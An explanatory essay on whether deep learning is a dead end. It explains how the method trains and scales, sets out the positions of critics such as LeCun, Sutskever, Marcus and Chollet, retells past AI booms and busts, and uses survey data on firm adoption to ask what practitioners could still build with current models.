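# Is deep learning a dead end? How the answer differs for practitioners and for those who expected general intelligence

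## How deep learning works and what scaling it means

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers, then run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use deep learning, as do systems that recognise images or predict the shapes of proteins. Critics have called the method a dead end for years, often while its uses were multiplying. Whether they are right depends partly on what people wanted from it, and partly on what training changes and which inputs developers can buy more of.

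The idea goes back to the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusted the strength of the connections between simple units based on experience. By 1971 most of the field preferred to code rules by hand. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and transcribed the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors could not put into words. Neural networks do not need such a transcript, and they took over the field again after the image-recognition network AlexNet beat the older methods in 2012.

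### One weight, one update

The units of a network are called neurons because they loosely resemble those in the brain. Each one takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

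Training starts with a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into one number. Suppose a network has just one weight, *w*, and predicts by multiplying the input by *w*. If *w* is 3 and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 10, the network predicts 6, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the squared error, it is 16.

Should *w* go up or down? Calculus gives the slope of the loss at the current weight, which is 2 × (prediction − answer) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by a small fraction of it that developers choose in advance, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

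new *w* = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

The prediction is now 7.6 and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps gradually bring *w* closer to 5, where the loss is zero. A learning rate of 0.3 would have moved the weight to 7.8 in the first step and raised the loss to about 31, which is why training uses many small steps.

A large model is trained by the same procedure, but has hundreds of billions of weights. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in a single pass backwards from the output layer, and the update adjusts them all at once, usually using the average slope over a batch of examples. No setting of the weights fits every example perfectly, so training reaches a compromise that captures regularities in the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with image networks, whose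 first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The edge detectors develop as training reduces the loss, without anyone programming them.

### From next-token prediction to a working assistant

A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The model's log-perplexity is its average loss over text it has not seen. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

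In this setup, the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything and developers can train on a large part of the internet. Nearly all of today's leading models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism computes how much each part of the input should count when the network processes a given token.

Developers build current systems in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which starts from random weights and trains the model on next-token prediction over an enormous body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because its training data includes lists of questions.

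Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes supervised fine-tuning as a usual first step. In this step, the model trains further on a smaller, high-quality set of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

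Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem and four of them reach the right answer. Training then shifts the weights to make the sort of working in those four more probable. If all sixteen had failed, there would be no success to reinforce, so later training depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites theoretical work from the year before showing that the success of post-training depends on how much probability the model already gives to good answers. In a post about its own pretraining, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that pretraining creates the capabilities, while reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and prompting draw them out, though it concedes that newer algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

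Distillation is a low-cost shortcut in post-training in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it spreads existing abilities more than it adds new ones.

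The next ingredient, test-time compute, is the computation used when somebody runs the finished model. Each token takes one run of the network, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of intermediate working before its answer gets a thousand extra runs to work on the problem. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use such "chains of thought" well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a forced interpretation of each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them against the clues and chose coffee. OpenAI notes that chains of thought do not improve a model's perplexity, although they raise its capabilities drastically,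 so the pretraining loss does not measure this kind of progress.

A language model still only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, the ordinary software around it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. To fix a bug, for example, the harness assembles a prompt with the instructions and the relevant code. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The same software can search the web, store notes in files or start further copies of the model. The distinction between model and harness also explains why people misunderstand each other about what "the model" can do. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system with web access, content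 filters and several models inside it.

### What developers increase when they scale

Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, more data and more weights while the method stays largely the same. For years the word referred almost entirely to pretraining, but now each stage can be scaled.

| Stage | What developers increase | Do the weights change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Number of weights, amount of data, compute for the run | Yes |
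| Post-training by reinforcement learning | Number of tasks, attempts per task, compute for the run | Yes |
| Test-time compute | Tokens of working per answer, number of answers to choose from | No |
| Harness | Tool calls, length of a run, copies of the model at work together | No |

The last two rows overlap, since more tool calls and more copies also mean more computation at the time of use. The upper rows also overlap. For example, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) presents a method that applies reinforcement learning to raw pretraining text, with no human labels.

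The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and larger pretraining runs. As an extreme example of the last row, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* claims, based on the company's own testing, that its newest model can coordinate hundreds of copies on one job, and sometimes more than a thousand.

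Spending on one of these inputs leaves less money for the others. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and every answer adds to the bill. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a response of 50,000 tokens, including its working, costs $2. Training and running costs affect each other, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run many times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* mentions a 2026 result in which "overtraining", or training a model on more data than its size would justify on training costs alone, becomes the economical choice once the compute for later use is also counted. A claim that "scaling" is working, or has stopped working, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which row of the table it refers to.

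### Fixed weights after release

The "no" entries in the table matter for several later arguments. A model's weights normally stay the same after developers release it, and Transformer describes them as frozen in time. Even if a user spends an afternoon correcting a model's mistakes, the next conversation will start with the same weights.

Models can learn within a conversation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. However, a model loses what it learned this way once the text is no longer in its prompt, unless the software running the model has saved some of that text to add to a later prompt.

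Fable 5.2 is an example. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that draws on the companies' own pages, Anthropic released it on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Its knowledge was already about five months out of date at release, and Anthropic plans to keep it available for at least a year. Anything more recent has to reach the model through its prompt, which can hold up to a million tokens, or through a tool such as web search. Developers also fine-tune released models, but this is a new round of training that the company decides to run and does not happen automatically through use.

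### Deep learning beyond language, and the frontier in late 2026

Language models get most of the attention, but the same training method applies to other kinds of data. In image recognition, the inputs are pixels and the outputs are probabilities for labels such as "cat" or "tumour". In weather forecasting, networks trained on decades of atmospheric records use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, and the software feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. In biology, AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and researchers can adapt similar models to related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. An objection to language models therefore does not necessarily apply to deep learning as a whole.

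The three big US laboratories all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account via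 MIT Technology Review, adds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that results were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When models had to design new evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful.

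## What "dead end" can mean, and who is asking

Both sides of the dead-end argument could cite METR's mixed results, partly because they mean different things by "dead end." People who call a research method a dead end may be making any of three separate claims. One is that the method has plateaued, so more of the same inputs no longer brings much improvement. Another is that the method cannot reach a stated goal, even if it keeps improving. The harshest is that anyone who still wants to reach the goal has to discard the work instead of building on it.

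Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company wants translations of its product manuals with fewer than five errors per thousand words. It trains a network on old translations, gets down to three errors, and finds that more training data doesn't lower the number further. The network has plateaued, but it meets the company's target, so the company will keep using it.

Next, the company wants a system that negotiates with foreign suppliers. Its translations may get better every year, but a program that only translates sentences will never decide what price to offer. The method is insufficient for negotiating even though it hasn't reached a plateau, and the translator would still be a useful part of a negotiating system. Meanwhile, a competitor has been writing translation rules by hand. Each new batch reduces the errors, and with enough rules the competitor would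 reach its target. But the work is slow, so the competitor eventually buys a trained network, which uses none of the rules. The rules left no usable remainder, although they were still improving and could have done the job.

People easily confuse a plateau with insufficiency, as happened with Ilya Sutskever's remarks in November 2025. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which puts research ahead of products. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". That sounds like a plateau, but he immediately added that they would keep improving without being "it", the kind of system he is after. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that within days he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing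 improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The clarified position is insufficiency without a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with "peter out".

A claim that progress will plateau also needs a date. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) described a dead end as possible but not imminent. It quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the data supported continuing success. OpenAI released GPT-3 the following year, so Etzioni was right about the near future, but that doesn't settle how long progress will continue.

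### Which methods the critics reject

People who call deep learning a dead end may mean different things by "deep learning". The narrowest meaning is scaling language models alone, with more text, weights and pretraining compute. A broader one is language models combined with reinforcement learning and tools, which is how developers build their leading systems in 2026. The broadest is every network trained by gradient descent, including image recognisers, AlphaFold and architectures not yet invented.

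An argument against scaling alone does not necessarily apply to the broader targets. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls it more or less a consensus that scaling language models will not lead to AGI or to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but cites no survey. Even if the consensus is right, it would not by itself show that the leading developers' current approach will fail, because they no longer rely on scaling alone.

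Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) sums up his view of them as "essentially a dead end" on the way to human-like intelligence. A notice from NYU (2026), where he teaches, lists a January New York Times headline that applies the same phrase to the whole industry's direction. He does not think adding tools is enough either, because he thinks almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions.

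But LeCun's alternative is also deep learning. His company AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, wants to train networks on video and other sensor data, rather than large amounts of text, to predict how the state of the world will change. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he advises researchers not to work on language models. This advice is about what to research, so it need not affect which software a company chooses for its accounts department.

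Sutskever also rejects the current recipe but not deep learning itself. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he has doubts about reinforcement learning as developers now practise it. But when Patel suggested why networks might struggle to judge halfway through a task whether it was going well, Sutskever teased him for his lack of faith and said there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

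The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that other techniques must supplement deep learning if the field is to reach AGI. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, suggests a plateau. In 2024, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would soften that title slightly, and that his main point was that language models "on their own" do not look like the answer to AGI.

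François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, takes a similar position. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he grants that deep learning has infinitely many uses but finds that it struggles to adapt to novelty. In an earlier post on the Keras blog, *The future of deep learning*, he expected later systems to combine neural network modules for intuition and pattern recognition with formal algorithmic modules for reasoning and abstraction.

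The table shows what each of them thinks of these methods as a route to human-level or general intelligence.

| Critic | Scaling language models alone | Language models with reinforcement learning and tools | All gradient-trained networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts (his alternative is one) |
| Sutskever | Rejects | Rejects in its current form | Accepts |
| Marcus | Rejects | Depends on whether the tools count as the missing supplement | Rejects unless other techniques supplement them |
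| Chollet | Rejects | Depends on whether the tools count as the missing supplement | Rejects unless formal algorithms supplement them |

Two entries are uncertain because of the harness. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is combined with formal software. That is at least close to what Marcus and Chollet asked for, though they could reasonably reply that the choice of program still comes from the network. None of the four argues that deep learning has produced nothing usable.

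### Two standards for the same method

LeCun divides the question in two. In *AI for the Real World*, he told the investor Annelies Gamble that today's models are useful and have a market. When it came to whether they will lead to human-level intelligence, his answer was "Absolutely no". Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs, and LeCun has a rival approach to sell. His first answer is therefore more credible than his second, because he gains nothing by conceding it.

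His first question applies what could be called the practitioner's standard, which is whether a method still has applications worth building, given their cost and error rate. His second applies the general-intelligence standard, which is whether the method leads to machines that match or exceed people at all kinds of tasks. A hospital considering a network to sort scans by urgency needs to know its price and how many urgent cases it misses. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the same method could lead to a machine that runs the hospital, but that matters most to a researcher who wants to build such a machine and is deciding how to spend the next ten years.

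Practitioners made this distinction long before ChatGPT. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), describes how people in machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s, who built systems for specific tasks, were quick to distinguish their work from the then-discredited field of AI. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, "machine learning" was shorthand for the parts of AI that worked. Someone working in the field came close to the same distinction in a forum discussion of *AI winter is well on its way*, writing that people who expected superintelligence from deep learning had probably never tried to use it on a real problem. The commenter thought it equally extreme to predict a collapse because self-driving cars and language software made silly mistakes.

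Some of AI's own pioneers expected general intelligence, so the standard is not just science fiction. Erik Larson, quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, contrasts the actual science of AI with the "pseudoscience of Hollywood and science fiction novelists". But Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1961 confidently expected the laboratory to produce something close to "the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

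Shannon's date was wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a much weaker reason to think the goal is impossible. LeCun and Sutskever also judge deep learning by the standard of general intelligence, so they are dissatisfied even with products that sell well. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. LeCun told his audience at Brown that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

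Semafor argues that LeCun is wrong to think it really matters whether language models lead to superintelligence. It says the models are here to stay, and that Meta, his former employer, has to become good at scaling them because every large technology company now does it. This is a fair point by the practitioner's standard, but it doesn't address whether language models can lead to general intelligence.

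Practitioners cannot entirely ignore the question of general intelligence, because their tools depend partly on money invested in pursuit of it. At Brown, LeCun said that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment counted on language models reaching human-level intelligence. If he is right about the investors, a disappointment could affect the supply and price of tools that work well. Sutskever is less worried about the companies and told Patel that even if they stalled, they could make "stupendous revenue", though maybe not profits.

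The O'Reilly essay, written when the Go program AlphaGo was a standard example of deep learning, applies both standards when it calls deep learning a "fruitful dead end". Deep learning was fruitful because it had a growing list of applications. The essay considered it a dead end for language, arguing that software would need to use the internal structure of language to understand it as well as people do, and that deep learning was a shortcut that kept researchers from asking how knowledge is structured.

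Part of this now looks wrong, because language models write fluently without anyone having built a grammar into them, although people still dispute how much they understand. Their fluency does not refute the complaint about the shortcut, since researchers may have neglected better questions precisely because the shortcut worked.

### The perceptron from 1958 to 2012

Neural networks have been considered a dead end before. The US Navy expected the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early network, to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to a 1958 New York Times report that Mitchell quotes.

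In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks cannot do. The usual textbook illustration is the function "exclusive or", which should output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b* and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold *t*. To get all four cases right, it needs:

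- for inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- for inputs 1 and 0: *a* > *t*
- for inputs 0 and 1: *b* > *t*
- for inputs 1 and 1: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can satisfy all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

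An extra layer solves the problem. One hidden unit can output 1 if at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 only if both are. The final unit can then subtract the second output from the first, which gives the correct answers for the four cases, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) recounts that extra layers made neural networks far more capable in principle, but no one knew how to train them, and most researchers then abandoned neural networks. In the 1980s the field regarded them as a dead end. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the extra layers. It took until 2012, and much faster computers, for Hinton and two of his students to beat the best image-recognition systems.

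Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks were insufficient. LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutskever mostly argue from how current systems learn and fail, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Progress also plateaued for a time after Minsky and Papert's work, since nobody could make multi-layer networks work. But the field was wrong to apply the result about single-layer networks to neural networks in general and to treat the idea as leaving nothing to build on, since today's models still use Rosenblatt's adjustable weights.

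This would have been little comfort to a practitioner in 1969. The image-recognition result came 43 years after *Perceptrons*, which is longer than most careers, and a company that needed working software in the meantime was right to use other methods.

MIT Technology Review told this history in September 2017 to ask whether researchers had got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation, in which case progress might soon plateau. Google researchers had published the transformer three months earlier, and developers have used backpropagation to train the large language models that followed. A plateau may still come, but the article's evidence, mainly that AI systems made silly errors and lacked common sense, was a poor guide to when.

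### Expert systems in the 1980s

While neural networks were out of favour, most attention went to a rival school. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe one tradition in AI that used logic and another that used statistics. The rival was the logical school, which held that minds and digital computers were both physical symbol systems, and that strings of bits could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers. Its commercial products were expert systems, programs of hand-written rules like the medical one from the 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the early 1980s investors hoped for quick applications in fields such as law and medicine.

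Some of these systems proved useful. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one called XCON to work out which components a customer's computer order required. But the systems fell short of the larger hopes for AI. The computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted in 1984 that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine, finance and other professions. When the Scientific American columnist asked him in 1998 how the prediction had held up, he laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." He explained that programs built for a specialised task can't easily be adapted to others.

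Mitchell blames the programs' brittleness. Their rules left out the common sense that experts use without noticing, so the programs often failed in new situations. In 1984 the researcher Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write common sense down as well. By the late 1980s the boom was over and funding was disappearing.

Expert systems were plainly insufficient by the standard of Hayes-Roth's prediction. They also left little for the next generation of AI to build on, since nobody could turn their rules into the weights of a network. The perceptron was almost the reverse. It did little for practitioners in the 1960s but gave later researchers their basic method. A method that produces working applications may therefore contribute little to its successor, and vice versa. Deep learning already has far more applications than expert systems ever did. It is harder to predict how much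 of it would go into a successor, as the 1969 verdict on neural networks showed.

The collapse also hurt people who had never promised to replace doctors. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. A practitioner whose order-checking program worked in 1987 still had a working program in 1990, but would probably have found it harder to fund the next one.

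### The first-step fallacy and the local maximum

A method can keep improving and gaining new uses without leading to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to describe the assumption that the first working programs already lie on a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

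The first of Mitchell's four fallacies about AI is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, each of which people greeted as a step towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle these people overlooked was common sense.

The faulty inference has two premises, that the system is getting better at certain tasks and that getting better at those tasks is progress toward general intelligence. People observe the first and take the second for granted. Dreyfus's objection removes the support for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, because some early successes do lead to the larger goal. The objection doesn't support Larson's stronger claim that success with narrow applications "gets us not one step closer to general intelligence". For that,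 he would need a separate argument that the second premise is false.

AI researchers publicly disputed Dreyfus's criticism. Papert (1968) subtitled his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies". A year later, he and Minsky published their own case against perceptrons.

The fallacy applies less well to language models than to Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. Improvement on thousands of tasks at once is better evidence for a continuum than improvement on one, but it is not conclusive, because those tasks may share something that others lack, such as people having written a lot about them.

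Another reply accepts that deep learning may be at a local maximum, a hilltop from which every small step leads down even though there is a higher hill elsewhere. Gamble asks whether language models are a "commercially viable local maximum". If they are, they could still supply parts of the answer. The O'Reilly essay notes that AlphaGo combined at least two deep networks with Monte Carlo tree search, an older technique for exploring possible moves. Marcus points to DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which joins a network to symbolic methods. Unlike the monkey's tree, which contains nothing useful for a rocket, a pattern recogniser can be a component of many larger systems.

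The best objection to this reply is that a method that works well enough keeps people from looking for a better one. The O'Reilly essay makes this complaint about the shortcut, and others now make it about language models. Sutskever thinks scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing and there are now more companies than ideas. Semafor suspects the boom may slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when leading academics had immense resources and could publish their discoveries immediately.

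But the boom has also paid for some of the search for a better approach, including more than $4 billion for SSI and AMI Labs together. Testing a new idea may not require the largest data centre. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He has an interest in saying so, since SSI has far less money than OpenAI. He also concedes that building the very best system takes much more compute, so even a researcher who finds a better approach with modest equipment may need the industry's data centres to make full use of it.

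## What practitioners could still build if models stopped improving

Practitioners have to work with the models they can get now, whether or not anyone finds a better method. Suppose no laboratory ever releases a better model than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the existing models stay on sale at roughly today's prices. Developers could still write new harnesses, connect the models to other data and fine-tune them for narrow jobs. How much useful work would be left?

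Practitioners could probably keep building new applications for years after models stopped improving. This assumes that present models can do many tasks for which people don't yet use them, and that putting a model to use takes years because it requires suitable data, software that connects the model to other systems, and changes in how people work.

Some of the work would be maintenance. By 2030, for example, someone would have to supply Fable 5.2 with about four years of new tax rules, drug approvals and software updates.

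### When delegating a task pays

The first premise doesn't require models to be reliable. Suppose a task takes a person *H* minutes. She gives it to a model that succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the attempt takes her *k* minutes. If the attempt is wrong, she throws it away and does the task herself. On average she spends:

*k* + (1 − *p*) × *H* minutes

Doing the task herself from the start takes *H* minutes, so delegating saves time on average when the checking time, *k*, is less than *pH*, the average time the model saves her before checking is counted.

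Consider a practitioner who can do a task in an hour or check a model's attempt in ten minutes, and who does the task herself when the model fails. If the model succeeds half the time, her average falls to 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. If it succeeds one time in ten, her average is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 minutes, which is longer than working without it. The break-even success rate is one in six, so a model that fails four times out of five is still barely worth using for this task.

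| Model's success rate | Average time with a 10-minute check | Average time with a 2-minute check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 30% | 52 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |

Practitioners could still improve these numbers if models stopped improving. Automatic tests, or a program that compares every figure in a draft with the original spreadsheet, would shorten the check without changing the model's weights. Supplying the right documents or splitting a job into smaller pieces can raise the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing one retry would cut the average time from 40 minutes to 30. In practice, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the true saving is smaller.

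The formula leaves out the time she spends writing instructions. More importantly, it holds only if her checking catches every failure. A mistake she misses could later do damage that takes far more than an hour to undo, and mistakes are easier to miss in long tasks. But she may be able to repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

### How far firms have got

The largest survey of American firms suggests that most have barely started using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to questions that the Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming and asks each to respond every twelve weeks. Only around 10%, or some 117,000 businesses, did so in this period.

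About 18% of firms had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. Of those, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing. When workers used generative AI for their own tasks, it was mainly to write or edit (85%), search for information or technical help (50%) and analyse documents (47%). Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. AI-related job cuts occurred in 2% of firms.

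AI use has grown since then, especially in large companies. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged six successive rounds of the survey and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI by early October 2026, up from around 30% in February. If that pace held, the remaining large firms would need roughly another four years to start using AI, and longer to use it well.

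Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the Bureau switched from asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function. Large firms' reported use had been about 12% two months earlier, so a reader who missed this change would think their use had more than tripled in a year. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order.

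The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of AI adoption in late 2025, which ranged from the Census Bureau's 18% to 78% in a survey of business executives. Part of the gap comes from whether a survey counts every firm equally or weights firms by employment. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that does. Weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. That is still far below 78%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as who answers and what they count as use.

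All of these surveys count a firm as a user no matter how little it uses AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, and that more than two thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Agents were rarer still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function. But in nearly every function, fewer than 10% used agents at scale, and even in IT about two thirds used none. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering. The survey predates the models of 2026, so these figures have probably risen.

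Small businesses show the same gap between trying AI and building it into their work. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, October 2026) covers a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small-business owners. Although 86% used AI, only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who have taken such a programme are probably keener on AI than most owners, so the low rate of integration is better evidence about small businesses in general than the high rate of use.

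Low use doesn't prove the first premise, that there is something left to gain. A roofing company, for example, may have tried a chatbot and found no use for it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI in the spring of 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. Some of that difference surely reflects how much of the work consists of text and data.

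But the same explanation doesn't apply to a firm with 250 employees. Practically every company of that size writes letters, looks things up and reads long documents, which are the tasks people already use AI for most, yet nearly 60% of such firms reported not using AI in any function. So the premise looks safe for modest help with office work, but less safe for bigger jobs, because none of the models Hong tried met Epoch's standard for an employee. The backlog that present models could clear is mostly parts of people's jobs.

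### Faster tasks and unchanged companies

According to the AI Index, studies of particular tasks found that AI raised marketing output by half, software developers' output by 26% and customer-support staff's output by about 15%. Gains were smaller in work that requires deeper reasoning. Yet nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

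Both findings can be true. Suppose a software project spends 30 working days on writing code and 70 on agreeing what to build, reviewing, testing and persuading customers to switch. If developers write code 26% faster, the 30 days shrink to about 24, and the project takes about 94 days instead of 100. Even a model that wrote all the code instantly would leave 70 days. To get more out of the same model, the company has to change the other parts of the project, as the second premise implies, for instance by automating tests or letting smaller teams decide what to build.

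Executives may also be poor judges of small effects. If a firm became 1% more productive over three years, they would struggle to separate AI's effect from that of everything else that had happened. Not every study finds so little. TechInformed describes an Atlanta Fed working paper that found gains in labour productivity, which varied by sector. The paper forecasts stronger gains in 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly also reported better commercial performance, but this is a correlation, and successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

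Most people pay little or nothing for generative AI, so company accounts leave out much of the benefit they get from it. The AI Index describes a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online choice experiments, with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026, to estimate how much users would need to be paid to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average rose from $98 to $125. Multiplying $125 by twelve months and by the roughly 115 million American adults who use the tools gives about $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

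The amounts varied widely around that average, though, and half of the users would have accepted $11.40 or less to give up every such tool for a month. Most of the $172 billion therefore comes from a minority who would find the tools very hard to give up, which fits the finding that frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value.

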